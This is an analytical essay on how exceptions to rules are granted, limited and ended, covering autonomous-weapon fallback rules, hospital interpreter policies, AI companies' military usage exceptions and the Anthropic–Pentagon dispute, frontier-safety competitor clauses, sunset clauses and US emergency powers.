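In the military, fallback use arises when a weapon loses contact with the person controlling it. The US Department of Defense's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons covered this case for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed aircraft, vehicles and vessels. These weapons had to be designed so that, if communications failed or became unreliable, they could attack only targets that "an authorized human operator" had already chosen.

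The 2023 text has no matching sentence, but the omission doesn't allow these weapons to choose their own targets when a link fails. The US Department of Defense still defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one intended to attack only targets that an operator has selected. A drone with a mode for finding new targets after jamming would count as autonomous, so it would need senior review unless another exemption or a waiver applied. A weapon must also stop or get instructions when an attack can't go as intended, and one that has lost contact can't get instructions, so it would have to stop.

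The revision still removed the 2012 requirement, which engineers could test by cutting the link and watching what the weapon did. The 2023 definition depends on what the weapon is "intended" to do. If a drone unexpectedly attacked a new target after losing contact, its designers would have broken a specific requirement in 2012. Under the newer text, the same event looks more like a failure, a term that expressly includes jamming and poor communications. The directive requires designers to reduce the probability and consequences of failures to acceptable levels, but explicitly doesn't require them to reach the lowest possible risk by never attacking.

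The gap matters more for weapons that may operate autonomously only while an operator supervises them. The operator must be able to stop an attack even if the weapon has failed. In networked defence, that ability may depend entirely on the link to a distant weapon. The directive does not specify what the weapon must do if the link fails, and a requirement to cease fire might leave a ship undefended. To write a clear fallback rule, drafters would have to decide in advance whether to accept that risk or the risk of the weapon continuing to fire unsupervised.

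In Ukraine, drones routinely lose contact with their pilots because both sides jam the radio links. With some drones, the pilot chooses a target while the link still works, and software can guide the drone to it after jamming cuts the link. Both versions of the US directive would treat this as semi-autonomous, since a person selected the target. But once the link is cut, the pilot can't call off the attack if civilians appear or soldiers try to surrender. Manufacturers have also promoted drones that can find targets by themselves. There is little reliable public evidence of how often anyone uses them that way, because it is seldom clear from a video of a strike whether a person or a program chose the target.

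The enemy does the jamming, so an army can't create this trigger as easily as a hospital can create a shortage of interpreters. But the army can decide how many drones each operator controls. An operator with 20 drones may have a working radio link to all of them and still have no time to answer a request from one. A military clause should treat a busy operator differently from a broken link, and should not let a weapon do more on its own because the army assigned too few people.

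### A weak and a strong hospital clause

A hospital might write its clause like this:

If no interpreter is available, staff may use the hospital's translation app. They should take care, and should involve an interpreter when possible.

Many sensible people would approve that wording, which resembles the sentence on Google Translate in the Worcestershire policy. It leaves "available" undefined and puts no duty on managers. A stronger version could read:

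Staff may use the hospital's translation app with a patient under these conditions:

1. The hospital keeps enough interpreters on duty for at least 97% of expected calls to reach one at once. If it expects to fall below this level, the chief operating officer must arrange outside interpreters or postpone non-urgent appointments, and must report the shortfall to the board.
2. Staff first call the hospital's interpreters and wait up to ten minutes, then call the outside telephone service. They may skip these steps only if the delay would put someone in danger.
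3. If nobody answers and the conversation can safely wait, staff postpone it or transfer the patient to a place that has an interpreter. Consent to planned surgery always waits.
4. If the conversation can't wait, staff use the app only for what the patient's immediate safety requires.
5. An interpreter goes over the conversation with the patient as soon as one is free, and within four hours at the latest. Staff then correct the patient's notes.

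The staffing floor in the first condition applies to managers, and the other conditions apply to staff. A nurse can still use the app when staffing falls below the floor, because a patient who can't breathe should not suffer for a mistake in the rota. Managers then have to find more interpreters or reduce demand. At a load of 3, the floor is seven interpreters, because six would leave 5.2% of calls unanswered.

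The ten-minute wait is useful because calls are short and interpreters soon become free. With five interpreters, it would cut fallback use from 11.0% to 2.6% if call lengths follow the exponential distribution that queueing models often assume. The second condition has its own exception because waiting is not always safe. A patient with chest pain, for example, may need to answer questions immediately. Hospitals would need to monitor that exception too, since staff could start to interpret "danger" more broadly.

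If nobody can be reached and no one makes a further decision, the safe default is to wait or transfer the patient. The weak clause instead lets the app take over as soon as an interpreter is missing. In a hospital, the safe default depends on the conversation. Postponing a talk about diet does almost no harm, but moving a patient with a serious head injury to another hospital for an interpreter could kill them, so a clinician has to decide whether a transfer is safe.

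The later review, which follows the US rule for unqualified interpreters, protects the patient only if a mistake can still be corrected. An interpreter who learns at 6 a.m. that a patient is allergic to penicillin may be too late if a nurse gave the drug at 3 a.m. Staff should therefore treat an answer obtained through the app as unconfirmed and, whenever they can, choose a treatment that would be safe even if the answer is wrong.

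### Testing both clauses on a planned shortage

Suppose the hospital decides in November to save money by cutting its night team from seven interpreters to four, starting in January. It receives 144 calls in a 12-hour night.

Under the weak clause, the number of calls that go to the app rises from about 3 to about 30 a night. Every call meets the trigger because all four interpreters are busy, so a reviewer who checked each use against the interpreters' call records would find nothing wrong. The hospital saves three salaries, and nobody has to tell the board about the increase.

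The November rota shows that the hospital will fall below its floor, so under the strong clause the chief operating officer must act before January and report the shortfall. If the cut goes ahead, the ten-minute wait reduces the unanswered calls from about 30 to about 12 a night. If the outside service answers nine in ten of those, about one call a night remains, and staff would use the app for it only if the conversation couldn't wait. The hospital also has to pay for the outside calls, so it saves less than it hoped.

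But waiting can hide a shortage. Cutting the number of interpreters from seven to four would raise the share of callers who have to wait from about 4% to about 39%. A hospital that published only its fallback share could make the cut look harmless even though many more patients and nurses were on hold. The staffing floor avoids this because it counts only the calls that an interpreter can answer immediately.

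A manager could also get around the floor by underestimating the expected calls. Staff who know nobody will answer tend to stop calling, so the call log shrinks and the hospital appears to need fewer interpreters. Suppose the twelve calls an hour came from 29% of the patients who needed an interpreter, the average that Li and colleagues found in emergency departments. If staff called for all of those patients, there would be about 41 calls an hour, and even seven interpreters would miss roughly 42% of them. The hospital should estimate demand from the languages patients give when they register.

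Unplanned shortages need different treatment. If three interpreters catch flu on the same night, the hospital misses its floor and reports it, but the board has little reason to blame anyone. If the same team is three people short every night for a month, sickness is no longer a good explanation. Under the strong clause, repeated shortfalls require the hospital to find more interpreters or reduce demand whatever the cause, so no one has to prove what the managers intended.

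A small hospital with two calls a night can't employ seven interpreters to meet its floor, but it can buy access to a shared telephone service and count that service's interpreters towards it. It would need to test the service with calls at 3 a.m. and in its patients' less common languages, to check that an interpreter answers at any hour as the contract promises.

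## Granting exceptions to selected customers of AI companies

An AI company can let one customer do what it forbids all others to do. The exception is usually a term in a contract, so the company earns money by granting it. Military and intelligence agencies are the clearest example, because the companies' rules on them have changed so much. Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic and Meta widened their exceptions for these agencies, while OpenAI and Google changed their main rules so that less of this work needed an exception.

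### Anthropic's exceptions for intelligence agencies

The clause in Anthropic's usage policy that lets the company agree on different restrictions with government customers has had the same wording since at least June 2024, including the phrase that leaves Anthropic to judge whether the safeguards are adequate. But the company has considerably changed what it allows under the clause.

In 2024 Anthropic announced exceptions allowing "carefully selected government agencies" to use its Claude models for legally authorised analysis of foreign intelligence. Its examples were combating human trafficking, identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and giving early warning of military action so that diplomats had time to prevent it. The company kept its bans on disinformation, designing or using weapons, censorship and malicious cyber operations. It also limited the exceptions "at present"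 to models at the second level of its scale of dangerous capabilities. It did not name the agencies or set an end date, though it promised to evaluate its partnerships regularly.

By January 2026 the exceptions had expanded beyond intelligence analysis. The usage policy for the US Department of Defense then also allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic may never have regarded a lawful military operation as "malicious", so the new terms did not necessarily contradict the old ban. But collecting intelligence differs from analysing it, and a reader of the 2024 announcement would not have expected it to cover attacks on computer systems.

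The exception widened through redrafted contracts. The clause in the public policy stayed the same, so comparing two versions of the policy would not have revealed the change. The wider terms are public partly because Anthropic and the government went to court.

Anthropic could not measure growth in use either. The court found that the limits were purely contractual, and that Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see directly how the department used Claude. The government version of Claude recorded risk scores for users' requests, but Anthropic could not access the scores.

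Anthropic's public policy for other customers has also become stricter on weapons and looser in form on policing. The weapons ban now lists targeting, fire control and arming drones. In 2024 Anthropic banned all official law enforcement use except back-office work and analysing data to find missing people. The current policy instead forbids particular uses, such as suggesting whom to arrest or predicting crime, and any law enforcement use that impairs civil liberties. This changes the main rule, because a police force no longer needs an exception for an unlisted task.

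However, the company kept its limit on surveillance. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America* describes complaints from law enforcement agencies that the policy was stifling their work.

### The dispute with the Department of War

In autumn 2025, while discussing whether to put Claude on its internal AI platform, GenAI.mil, the Department of Defense told Anthropic to remove all usage restrictions and accept a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of the restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

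Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the refusal in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He thought fully autonomous weapons might one day be essential to national defence, but his main objection was that current AI models were too unreliable to control them. He also argued that surveillance law was out of date. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. A contract that allowed every lawful use would allow the government to use AI in this way.

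Amodei called the two bans "exceptions". In 2024 Anthropic had used that word for the permissions it gave to intelligence agencies, because the main rule was a ban. By 2026 the main rule for this customer had changed from a ban to permission. This happened through a series of contract terms, and the company never announced it as a change of policy.

The department objected to a supplier having any say over lawful military operations. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power". Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, later described a December 2025 meeting at which Anthropic's leaders reportedly said the department could call them in real time to request an exception to one of the bans. The court found no evidence that the company had sought any operational role beyond its usage policy.

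If Michael's account is right, Anthropic was offering to waive its restrictions for individual operations. That could work for an operation planned months ahead, but a commander under attack could not wait for a company executive to answer the phone. Such waivers would also have been hard to reconcile with Amodei's view, in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), that private companies should not be involved in operational decisions. A company that holds this view has to agree on permitted categories of use in advance.

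Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept the new term. When it refused, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the department had relied on two different laws.

On 27 August 2026 the court in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, but noted that the department was free to choose another supplier. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law, two to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the majority thought the department had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, and found no causal link to the company's advocacy of AI safety.

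The judges also differed over how much control Anthropic had. The California court accepted that the company could not alter or shut down a model once the department was running it. The Washington majority replied that the department would need new versions, and that Anthropic shaped each one's behaviour through training. Both points are correct. A supplier may be unable to interfere with a model already in use but still decide what later versions will refuse to do.

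Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson warned in dissent that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation. This affects every company that sells to the department, because a company can hardly decide independently whether to grant an exception if refusing could get it excluded as a security threat. The majority answered that the president and the secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

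On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic had kept both bans and lost its contracts with the department as a result. Other parts of the government continued to work with it on its Mythos model.

### Meta's growing list of countries

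Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models, so anyone can download and run them privately. The licence forbids military, warfare and espionage uses, but in November 2024 Meta announced that it would make Llama available to US agencies working on defence and national security, and to contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Palantir. It soon confirmed similar access for Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In September 2025 it added France, Germany, Italy, Japan and South Korea, along with NATO and EU institutions.

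Meta widened this exception by redrafting it, adding customers to the list through announcements. The widening also fits one of the slippery-slope mechanisms Eugene Volokh described, because if Britain qualifies as a democratic ally, Meta would struggle to justify refusing Japan.

Whether the additions went beyond the original purpose is debatable. Meta had argued from the start that American models should become the standard in the democratic world, ahead of Chinese ones. Adding the later countries fit that aim, but fit less well with a purpose limited to US national security.

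Meta also has little power to enforce the limits of its list. Shortly before the first announcement, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a military tool on an older Llama model. Meta called this use unauthorised, but it could not switch off a model that someone had already downloaded. An exception for a downloadable model therefore mainly affects customers who obey licences, such as large defence contractors.

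### How OpenAI and Google changed their main rules

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses. The company then deleted those words but kept a ban on using its products to develop weapons or harm people. It said the new policy was clearer and that some national security work, such as helping a Pentagon research agency with cybersecurity, fitted its mission. In October 2025, OpenAI added a requirement that national security and intelligence customers get its approval first, which made the policy closer to a system of waivers than a general ban.

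Google made a similar change. Employee protests in 2018 led the company to leave Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon (Fortune, 2026). Google then published principles ruling out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms. It dropped those commitments in February 2025, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security.

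Both companies rewrote the ban itself rather than widening an exception to it. When a company rewrites a rule openly, critics have a specific change to oppose, whereas Anthropic's wider contract terms attracted little attention until the dispute. But rewriting a rule also affects every customer at once. OpenAI didn't draw attention to the deletion, so readers had to compare the old and new policies to notice it.

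The Pentagon's contracts with the three companies now differ mainly in how they limit weapons and surveillance, and in who controls the technical safeguards. The Anthropic column describes the company's terms before the dispute, and the Google column is based on press reports.

| Point | Anthropic, January 2026 | OpenAI, March 2026 | Google, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General permission | Fewer bans than in the public policy | "All lawful purposes" | "Any lawful government purpose" |
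| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent direction of weapons where law or department policy requires human control | Not to be used "without appropriate human oversight and control" |
| Domestic surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional surveillance of US persons | Not to be used for mass surveillance, perhaps with the same qualification as for weapons |
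| Technical safeguards | Company cannot use them to enforce the limits | Company keeps "full discretion" | Company helps to adjust them at the government's request |
| How the terms became public | Court case and company statements | Company published extracts | Press reports |

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) appeared on 28 February, the day after the deadline for Anthropic, and described three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions. The published contract's limit on weapons is narrower, because it applies only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The department's directive calls only for "appropriate levels of human judgment", a looser standard than human control.

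OpenAI said that future changes to the law or to department policy would not loosen the contract, because it refers to the rules as they exist today. The contract gives the directive's date, 25 January 2023. But the sentence that limits weapons refers to "Department policy" without a date, so the department could argue that a later policy applies.

OpenAI's better argument is that it will run its models only in the cloud, under safeguards it controls, and will not install them on weapons. It expects these arrangements and its staff with security clearances to let it verify that the department is respecting the limits. Anthropic had no comparable way to check. However, a model in the cloud could still help choose targets and send them to a weapon elsewhere, so cloud deployment doesn't prevent every use that critics fear.

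On 2 March OpenAI added a clause forbidding intentional domestic surveillance, including with data bought from companies, and said that serving intelligence agencies such as the NSA would require a new agreement. The new wording was stricter and addressed the purchased records that had worried Amodei. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" still leave room for collecting Americans' data by accident or as a by-product of foreign surveillance.

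Critics doubted OpenAI's assurances. Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called the company's claim about domestic surveillance "misleading at best", and The Intercept (2026) objected that the company had offered no proof. Outsiders can examine the wording of published extracts, but they can't tell whether another part of the contract weakens it.

Google's terms appear to give the government more freedom. eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'* quotes wording obtained by The Information, a technology publication, in which the parties agree that Google's models "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without proper human oversight and control. Because the wording is "should not" rather than "shall not", it may be advice rather than a duty. It is also unclear whether the oversight condition applies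 only to weapons or would also allow mass surveillance under human oversight. Google has no right to veto lawful government decisions.

More than 560 employees urged Google's chief executive to refuse a classified AI deal with the Pentagon before the company signed one, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. Google said it was proud to join other AI and cloud companies in supporting national security, according to a statement in the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). In February, however, Google had withdrawn from a $100 million Pentagon competition to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, as Tom's Hardware reports.

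All of these were changes to written terms. There is no public evidence that officials have also read any of these contracts more broadly than their wording allows, but much of the use is classified, so outsiders would probably not find out if they had.

### Relaxing a safeguard because a competitor has

AI companies also publish frontier safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous capabilities they will test for and the safeguards they will apply. Some contain an exception that allows the company to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model with weaker ones.

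The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has the most detailed clause of this kind. Before relaxing its safeguards, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that a competitor has released such a system without comparable safeguards, and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's, and share information to support the claim that they are.

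The promise of a public acknowledgement should make any use of the clause easy to detect. When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it applied the framework's stronger safeguards against biological misuse and did not invoke the clause.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025 is looser. It recommends some safeguards for the whole industry and says that the company's own adoption of them may depend on whether others adopt something similar. It doesn't specify what event would trigger the exception or set a minimum level of protection. If Google declined to adopt a safeguard on these grounds, outsiders would struggle to tell whether it had used an exception.

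Competitor clauses can let the least careful company set the standard for everyone, although there is a reasonable case for them. If criminals can already get dangerous help from one company's model, strict safeguards on another's may prevent little harm and drive legitimate users away. But suppose two companies' safeguards score 8 and 6 out of 10, and a third company releases a comparable model that scores 1. The first two could lower their safeguards to 2 and still be more protective than the third. Each could also truthfully say it had added little to the existing risk, although attackers would now have three weakly protected models to choose from.

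OpenAI's condition on overall risk should prevent this, but OpenAI decides whether the condition holds. A stronger clause would require an outside evaluator to confirm both that the competitor's safeguards are weak and how the change affects risk, and would restore OpenAI's original safeguard if the competitor improved.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* also used to contain a competitor clause, as an exception to the company's commitment to pause development if a model became too dangerous for the safeguards then available. The clause, in a footnote, allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones, as long as Anthropic acknowledged the risk and pressed the US government to regulate.

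In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its unilateral commitment to pause. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world could become less safe. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what the whole industry should do. It keeps a narrower commitment to delay development, which depends partly on whether Anthropic believes it is well ahead of its competitors.

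To do this, Anthropic openly changed the main rule rather than invoking the footnote, and the reasoning behind a narrow exception became part of the policy's basic structure. An open change is more honest than keeping a pause commitment that the company no longer expected to honour. But a commitment to pause matters most when competitors are not pausing, which is when the new policy is weakest.

### Deciding who may grant an exception

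A software company with 20 customers faces the same choices on a smaller scale. Suppose it sells a medical translation app and forbids hospitals from using it to explain surgery or medicines. Its largest customer, which provides a third of its revenue, asks to use the app to translate instructions for taking tablets at home.

The account manager should not make this decision alone, because losing the customer would hurt them far more than a mistranslated dose would. Lawrence Mulloy had a similar conflict at NASA. The company could also require approval from someone whose pay doesn't depend on sales, such as its head of clinical safety. That person needs the power to refuse, because if they can only advise, the exception may be approved with their objection noted in the file.

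Anthropic's usage policy leaves the judgment to "Anthropic" without naming a role or requiring a second approver. The company's internal rules may name a role and require a second approver, but customers and the public can't tell from the clause. Google's withdrawal from the drone competition suggests that an internal review can stop a valuable project, though the ethics review may not have been the only reason Google withdrew.

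A second approver is still an employee, and a chief executive can overrule or replace them. For the largest contracts, a company could require a vote of its board, or of an outside panel whose members have the necessary security clearances. A vote takes longer, which is a problem when a customer has an urgent need. It also gives negotiators a credible reason to refuse a deadline like the one Hegseth set, because they could not lawfully sign before the vote.

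The company must also decide whether each exception will be a precedent for the next. Suppose the translation company compares each new request with the most generous contract it has signed, and every fifth customer gets permission for one more use than that contract allows. After 20 customers, the most generous contract allows four additional uses, and nobody has considered whether they are safe together. If the company instead compares each request with the original rule, four customers have one additional use each.

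Competitors and customers will treat an exception as a precedent even if the company writes in the contract that it sets none. OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer its terms to every AI company. Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon* describes the language of Google's later deal as similar to OpenAI's and xAI's. Hegseth had already cited other vendors' compliance as an argument against Anthropic. Before granting an exception, a company should therefore ask whether it would accept the same terms for every similar customer. If so, it can write a standing exemption with clear conditions. Otherwise, it should be able to explain what makes this customer different without mentioning the size of the contract.

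Finally, the company has to decide what to publish about each exception. Customers' names may need to stay secret, especially in intelligence work, but the permitted uses usually don't. OpenAI published the main terms of a classified deployment within a day of the agreement. A useful public entry for each exception would list the rule relaxed, the kind of customer, the permitted uses, the models covered, the date, and each approver's role. If Anthropic had published such an entry whenever it widened its government contracts, readers could have seen when its exception for analysing intelligence grew to include offensive cyber operations.

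## Setting an end date and the terms of renewal

Anthropic set no end date when it announced its exceptions for intelligence agencies in 2024, and the notices that Congress receives about weapons waivers give only an expected one. An exception without an end date continues until someone makes the effort to stop it. A sunset clause ends a rule or exception on a set date unless someone renews it, so whoever wants to keep it must make the effort to renew it.

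Lauenroth (2025), in *The Critical Nature of Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation*, argues that the burden of justifying a power belongs with the people using it, because they know most about whether it works. A sunset clause also reduces the number of votes needed to end a power. The president can veto a law that repeals a permanent power, so Congress usually needs a two-thirds majority in both chambers to end one. If the power has an expiry date, Congress can end it by not renewing it.

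### Choices about the end date

A fixed date is easy to check, but it may come before the need has passed or long after. An end tied to an event fits the need better if everyone can see the event, such as an interpreter joining the call. "Until staffing improves" is much weaker, because somebody has to declare that staffing has improved, and the people who benefit from the exception have little reason to do so. A clause can also set both an event and a date, with the exception ending at whichever comes first.

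The writer must also decide whether an exception is renewed if nobody responds. The University of Birmingham's *Sunset Clauses* (2018) describes two procedures that the British Parliament uses for orders of this kind. The affirmative procedure requires both Houses to vote for the order, while the negative procedure lets it take effect after a set period unless one House objects. A company that renews a waiver unless its safety team objects within a week is using the negative procedure, so the waiver continues even if the whole team is on holiday that week.

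The number of renewals matters as much as the length of each term. If each term lasts T and reviewers renew with probability r each time, the exception lasts T ÷ (1 − r) on average. A 30-day waiver that reviewers renew nine times in ten lasts 300 days on average. A limit of one renewal cuts the average to 30 + 0.9 × 30 = 57 days. Shorter terms help only if reviewers stay as strict at each review. If they approve 99% of monthly renewals, an exception lasts 100 months on average, the same as if they approve 88% of yearly renewals.

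### Britain's temporary terrorism powers

Britain's first Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act became law on 29 November 1974, eight days after bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people. It let ministers ban organisations and exclude people from Great Britain, and let the police hold suspects for longer without charge. It would expire after six months unless Parliament renewed it. Parliament renewed it, then replaced it with temporary Acts in 1976, 1984 and 1989, which it also renewed. The *Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act 1989 (Continuance) Order 2000* (2000) renewed the powers for the last time before Parliament made most of them permanent that July.

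The permanent law was also broader. According to the official notes in the Home Office and Northern Ireland Office's *Terrorism Act 2000* (2000), the government had designed the earlier laws for terrorism connected with Northern Ireland, and Parliament had later extended some provisions to certain kinds of international terrorism. The new Act covered all terrorism, including domestic terrorism, and its definition included religious and ideological motives and the disruption of important computer systems. Renewal and redrafting had both widened an exception that began as a six-month response to one conflict.

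Parliament was not necessarily careless in 2000. The Act followed a judge's inquiry and a public consultation, and it gave banned organisations a new right of appeal. Making the law permanent may also have been more honest than still calling it "temporary" in its 26th year. But Parliament gave up the yearly vote on the main powers and kept only a yearly report. It kept annual renewal for special measures in Northern Ireland, and those measures would end after five years. In the Commons debate that March, recorded in Hansard (2000), the MP Kevin McNamara objected that five years was too long to go without a debate on such powers.

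### Do legislatures really review what they renew?

Later British renewals were often hurried. In *Sunset Clauses in Anti-Terrorism Laws* (PSA Parliaments, 2016), the legal researcher Jessie Blackbourn reports that only four members of the House of Lords, including the minister proposing renewal, spoke in the 2003 debate on renewing the power to detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely. Britain's highest court later found that this power breached human rights law. Thirteen MPs attended the Commons debate on the first renewal of control orders, which let ministers restrict suspects' movements and contacts without a trial.

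When Parliament replaced control orders in 2011, some members of the Lords wanted annual renewal kept so that the new powers would remain visibly temporary. Parliament chose a five-year term instead, and a minister said he expected "a considered review" when it ended. The less frequent review was no more thorough. In 2016 a Commons committee spent 32 minutes on the renewal. The government had published its figures on use an hour and a half earlier, and the opposition members did not seem to know about them. Nobody gave the committee any evidence on whether the powers had worked. The full House then approved the renewal without debate.

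Blackbourn points out that a sunset clause has not failed just because the powers are renewed, since they may still be useful. The renewal debates also gave opponents a chance to challenge the powers. In 2010 the Lords came within eight votes of rejecting the renewal of control orders, even though by convention they do not defeat renewal orders.

Research from other countries is similarly discouraging. IRPP's *Fixing the Deficiencies in Parliamentary Review of Anti-Terrorism Law* calls Canadian parliamentary review of national security "largely perfunctory". Scoop's *Counterterrorism Watchdog Needed* reports New Zealand legal scholar John Ip's view that legislatures rarely repeal counterterrorism laws. In Australia, AUSPUBLAW's *The Dangers of Sunsets in National Security* (2016) predicted that politics would decide the future of the intelligence service's powers to detain and question people,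 whatever an independent reviewer found. Parliament extended those powers several times, then in 2020 abolished the detention power but broadened the questioning power, so the outcome only partly contradicts the prediction.

These are mostly accounts of a few controversial laws by scholars who already wanted better oversight. None compares similar powers with and without end dates, so they show that reviews are often poor but not that sunset clauses make no difference. Counterterrorism law is also a hard test for sunset clauses, because a politician who lets a power lapse can expect blame for the next attack.

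An end date can also do harm by making a drastic measure easier to accept. Lauenroth replies that temporary laws and overreach tend to occur together because both follow crises, and that one need not cause the other. This is possible, but the worry is familiar from requests justified as "only for a month". It helps to ask whether the approver would accept the exception if it lasted for years.

### The Patriot Act's expiring sections

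After the attacks of September 2001, the USA PATRIOT Act gave American investigators broader surveillance powers. *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions* (Liu, 2021) covers three controversial powers with end dates, two from that Act and one from a 2004 law. The best known, Section 215, let investigators obtain a court order for "any tangible thing" relevant to certain investigations. Earlier law had covered only records from four kinds of business, including hotels and car rental firms.

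Congress first set the powers to expire at the end of 2005. It extended them at least eight times, once for 34 days and once for about four and a half years. Some renewals brought real changes. The first long renewal required investigators to give a court facts showing that the records were relevant. Previously, they only had to state what the records were for. In 2015 Congress put new limits on surveillance, after Edward Snowden's leaks revealed that the National Security Agency was collecting Americans' telephone records in bulk. Congress had passed several earlier extensions while the public did not know about this programme. The 2015 deadline gave the programme's opponents leverage, but they knew what to oppose only because of the leak.

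The powers finally lapsed on 15 March 2020 because the two chambers did not agree on a bill. The Senate passed a 77-day extension, but the House left Washington without voting on it, according to EFF, a digital rights group. A year later Congress had still not renewed them. Lauenroth would call this the proper default, since their supporters had failed to win a vote. But Congress never decided that investigators no longer needed the powers, and an automatic lapse can remove a useful exception as easily as a bad one.

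The lapse was also incomplete, because investigators could still use the powers for investigations that had begun, or offences that had occurred, before the end date. This protects work in progress, but a long investigation can keep an expired power in use for years. In June 2026, a failed House vote left another surveillance power, Section 702, about to expire, and CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026) described a debate over what a lapse would change. Anyone writing an exception should decide what its expiry will change before granting it.

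### National emergencies that last for decades

Declaring a national emergency gives an American president extra powers under many laws. A Senate committee formed in 1973 found four emergencies still in force, including Franklin Roosevelt's banking emergency of 1933, as Little recounts for the History website. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which ended all four and made any new emergency expire after a year unless the president renewed it.

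More than 40 US national emergencies were in force in 2025. The oldest dates from 14 November 1979, when Iranian militants were holding American diplomats hostage in Tehran. The hostages went home in January 1981, but President Trump has extended the emergency into its 48th year, on the grounds that relations with Iran "have not yet normalized" and that the two countries are still carrying out the agreements of 1981 (White House, *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran*, 2026). In September he also renewed the emergency that followed the 2001 attacks, for the 25th year in a row (Zhang, *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*, 2026).

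Most of the long-running emergencies provide the legal basis for economic sanctions, and many are renewed because ending them would also end sanctions that Congress may support. But this makes them an ordinary tool of foreign policy, and no one can tell from the word "emergency" how urgent the situation is anymore.

The yearly deadline has so little effect because the president both uses the powers and decides whether to renew them. The 1976 law also required each chamber of Congress to consider every six months whether an emergency should end, but neither held a vote until 2019. Since a 1983 Supreme Court decision, a majority that wants to end an emergency must also overcome a presidential veto. The legal scholars Ilya Somin and Joshua Braver want short expiry periods, approval by Congress and closer review by the courts, according to EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits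 on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026). Approval by Congress would make the largest difference, because it would take the decision away from the person who uses the powers.

### Prescribing controlled drugs remotely

Since 2008, American law has generally required a doctor to examine a patient in person before prescribing controlled drugs over the internet. The law is named after Ryan Haight, an 18-year-old who died from an overdose of a painkiller that an online doctor had prescribed without ever examining him. It makes an exception for certain kinds of telemedicine, including telemedicine during a public health emergency.

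The COVID-19 pandemic activated that exception in 2020, and doctors began to prescribe stimulants, sedatives and treatments for opioid addiction by video to patients they had never met. The emergency ended in May 2023. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) and the health department extended the permission four times, first to November 2023 and then to the end of 2024, 2025 and 2026. It therefore outlasted the emergency by more than three years.

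The Drug Enforcement Administration published a permanent rule, *Special Registrations for Telemedicine and Limited State Telemedicine Registrations* (2026), on 2 December 2026. Doctors who prescribe this way will need a special registration from 1 January 2027. Only certain specialists, such as psychiatrists, can use it to prescribe the most tightly controlled category of permitted drugs, which includes Adderall. Doctors must also check state databases for a patient's other prescriptions. The temporary permission runs alongside the new system until 15 August 2027 to give doctors time to register.

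The main argument for continuing the permission was that patients had come to depend on it. The psychiatrist Sid Khurana says in *New DEA rule changes how you can get Xanax, Adderall via telehealth* (Backus, 2026) that a sudden end would have disrupted care for thousands of people. One of his patients in rural Nevada might have faced a six-hour drive. Telehealth lobbyists still think parts of the permanent rule could restrict access, according to *DEA finalizes telehealth prescribing framework for controlled substances* (Vaidya, 2026).

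Remote care also appears to have worked for some patients. Christopher Jones and colleagues found in 2022 that Medicare patients who received telehealth for opioid addiction during the pandemic were more likely to stay on their medication and less likely to need treatment for an overdose. Patients were not randomly assigned to telehealth, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the result. The permission also enabled abuse. In November 2025 a jury convicted the founder of Done, an online company, of illegally distributing Adderall.

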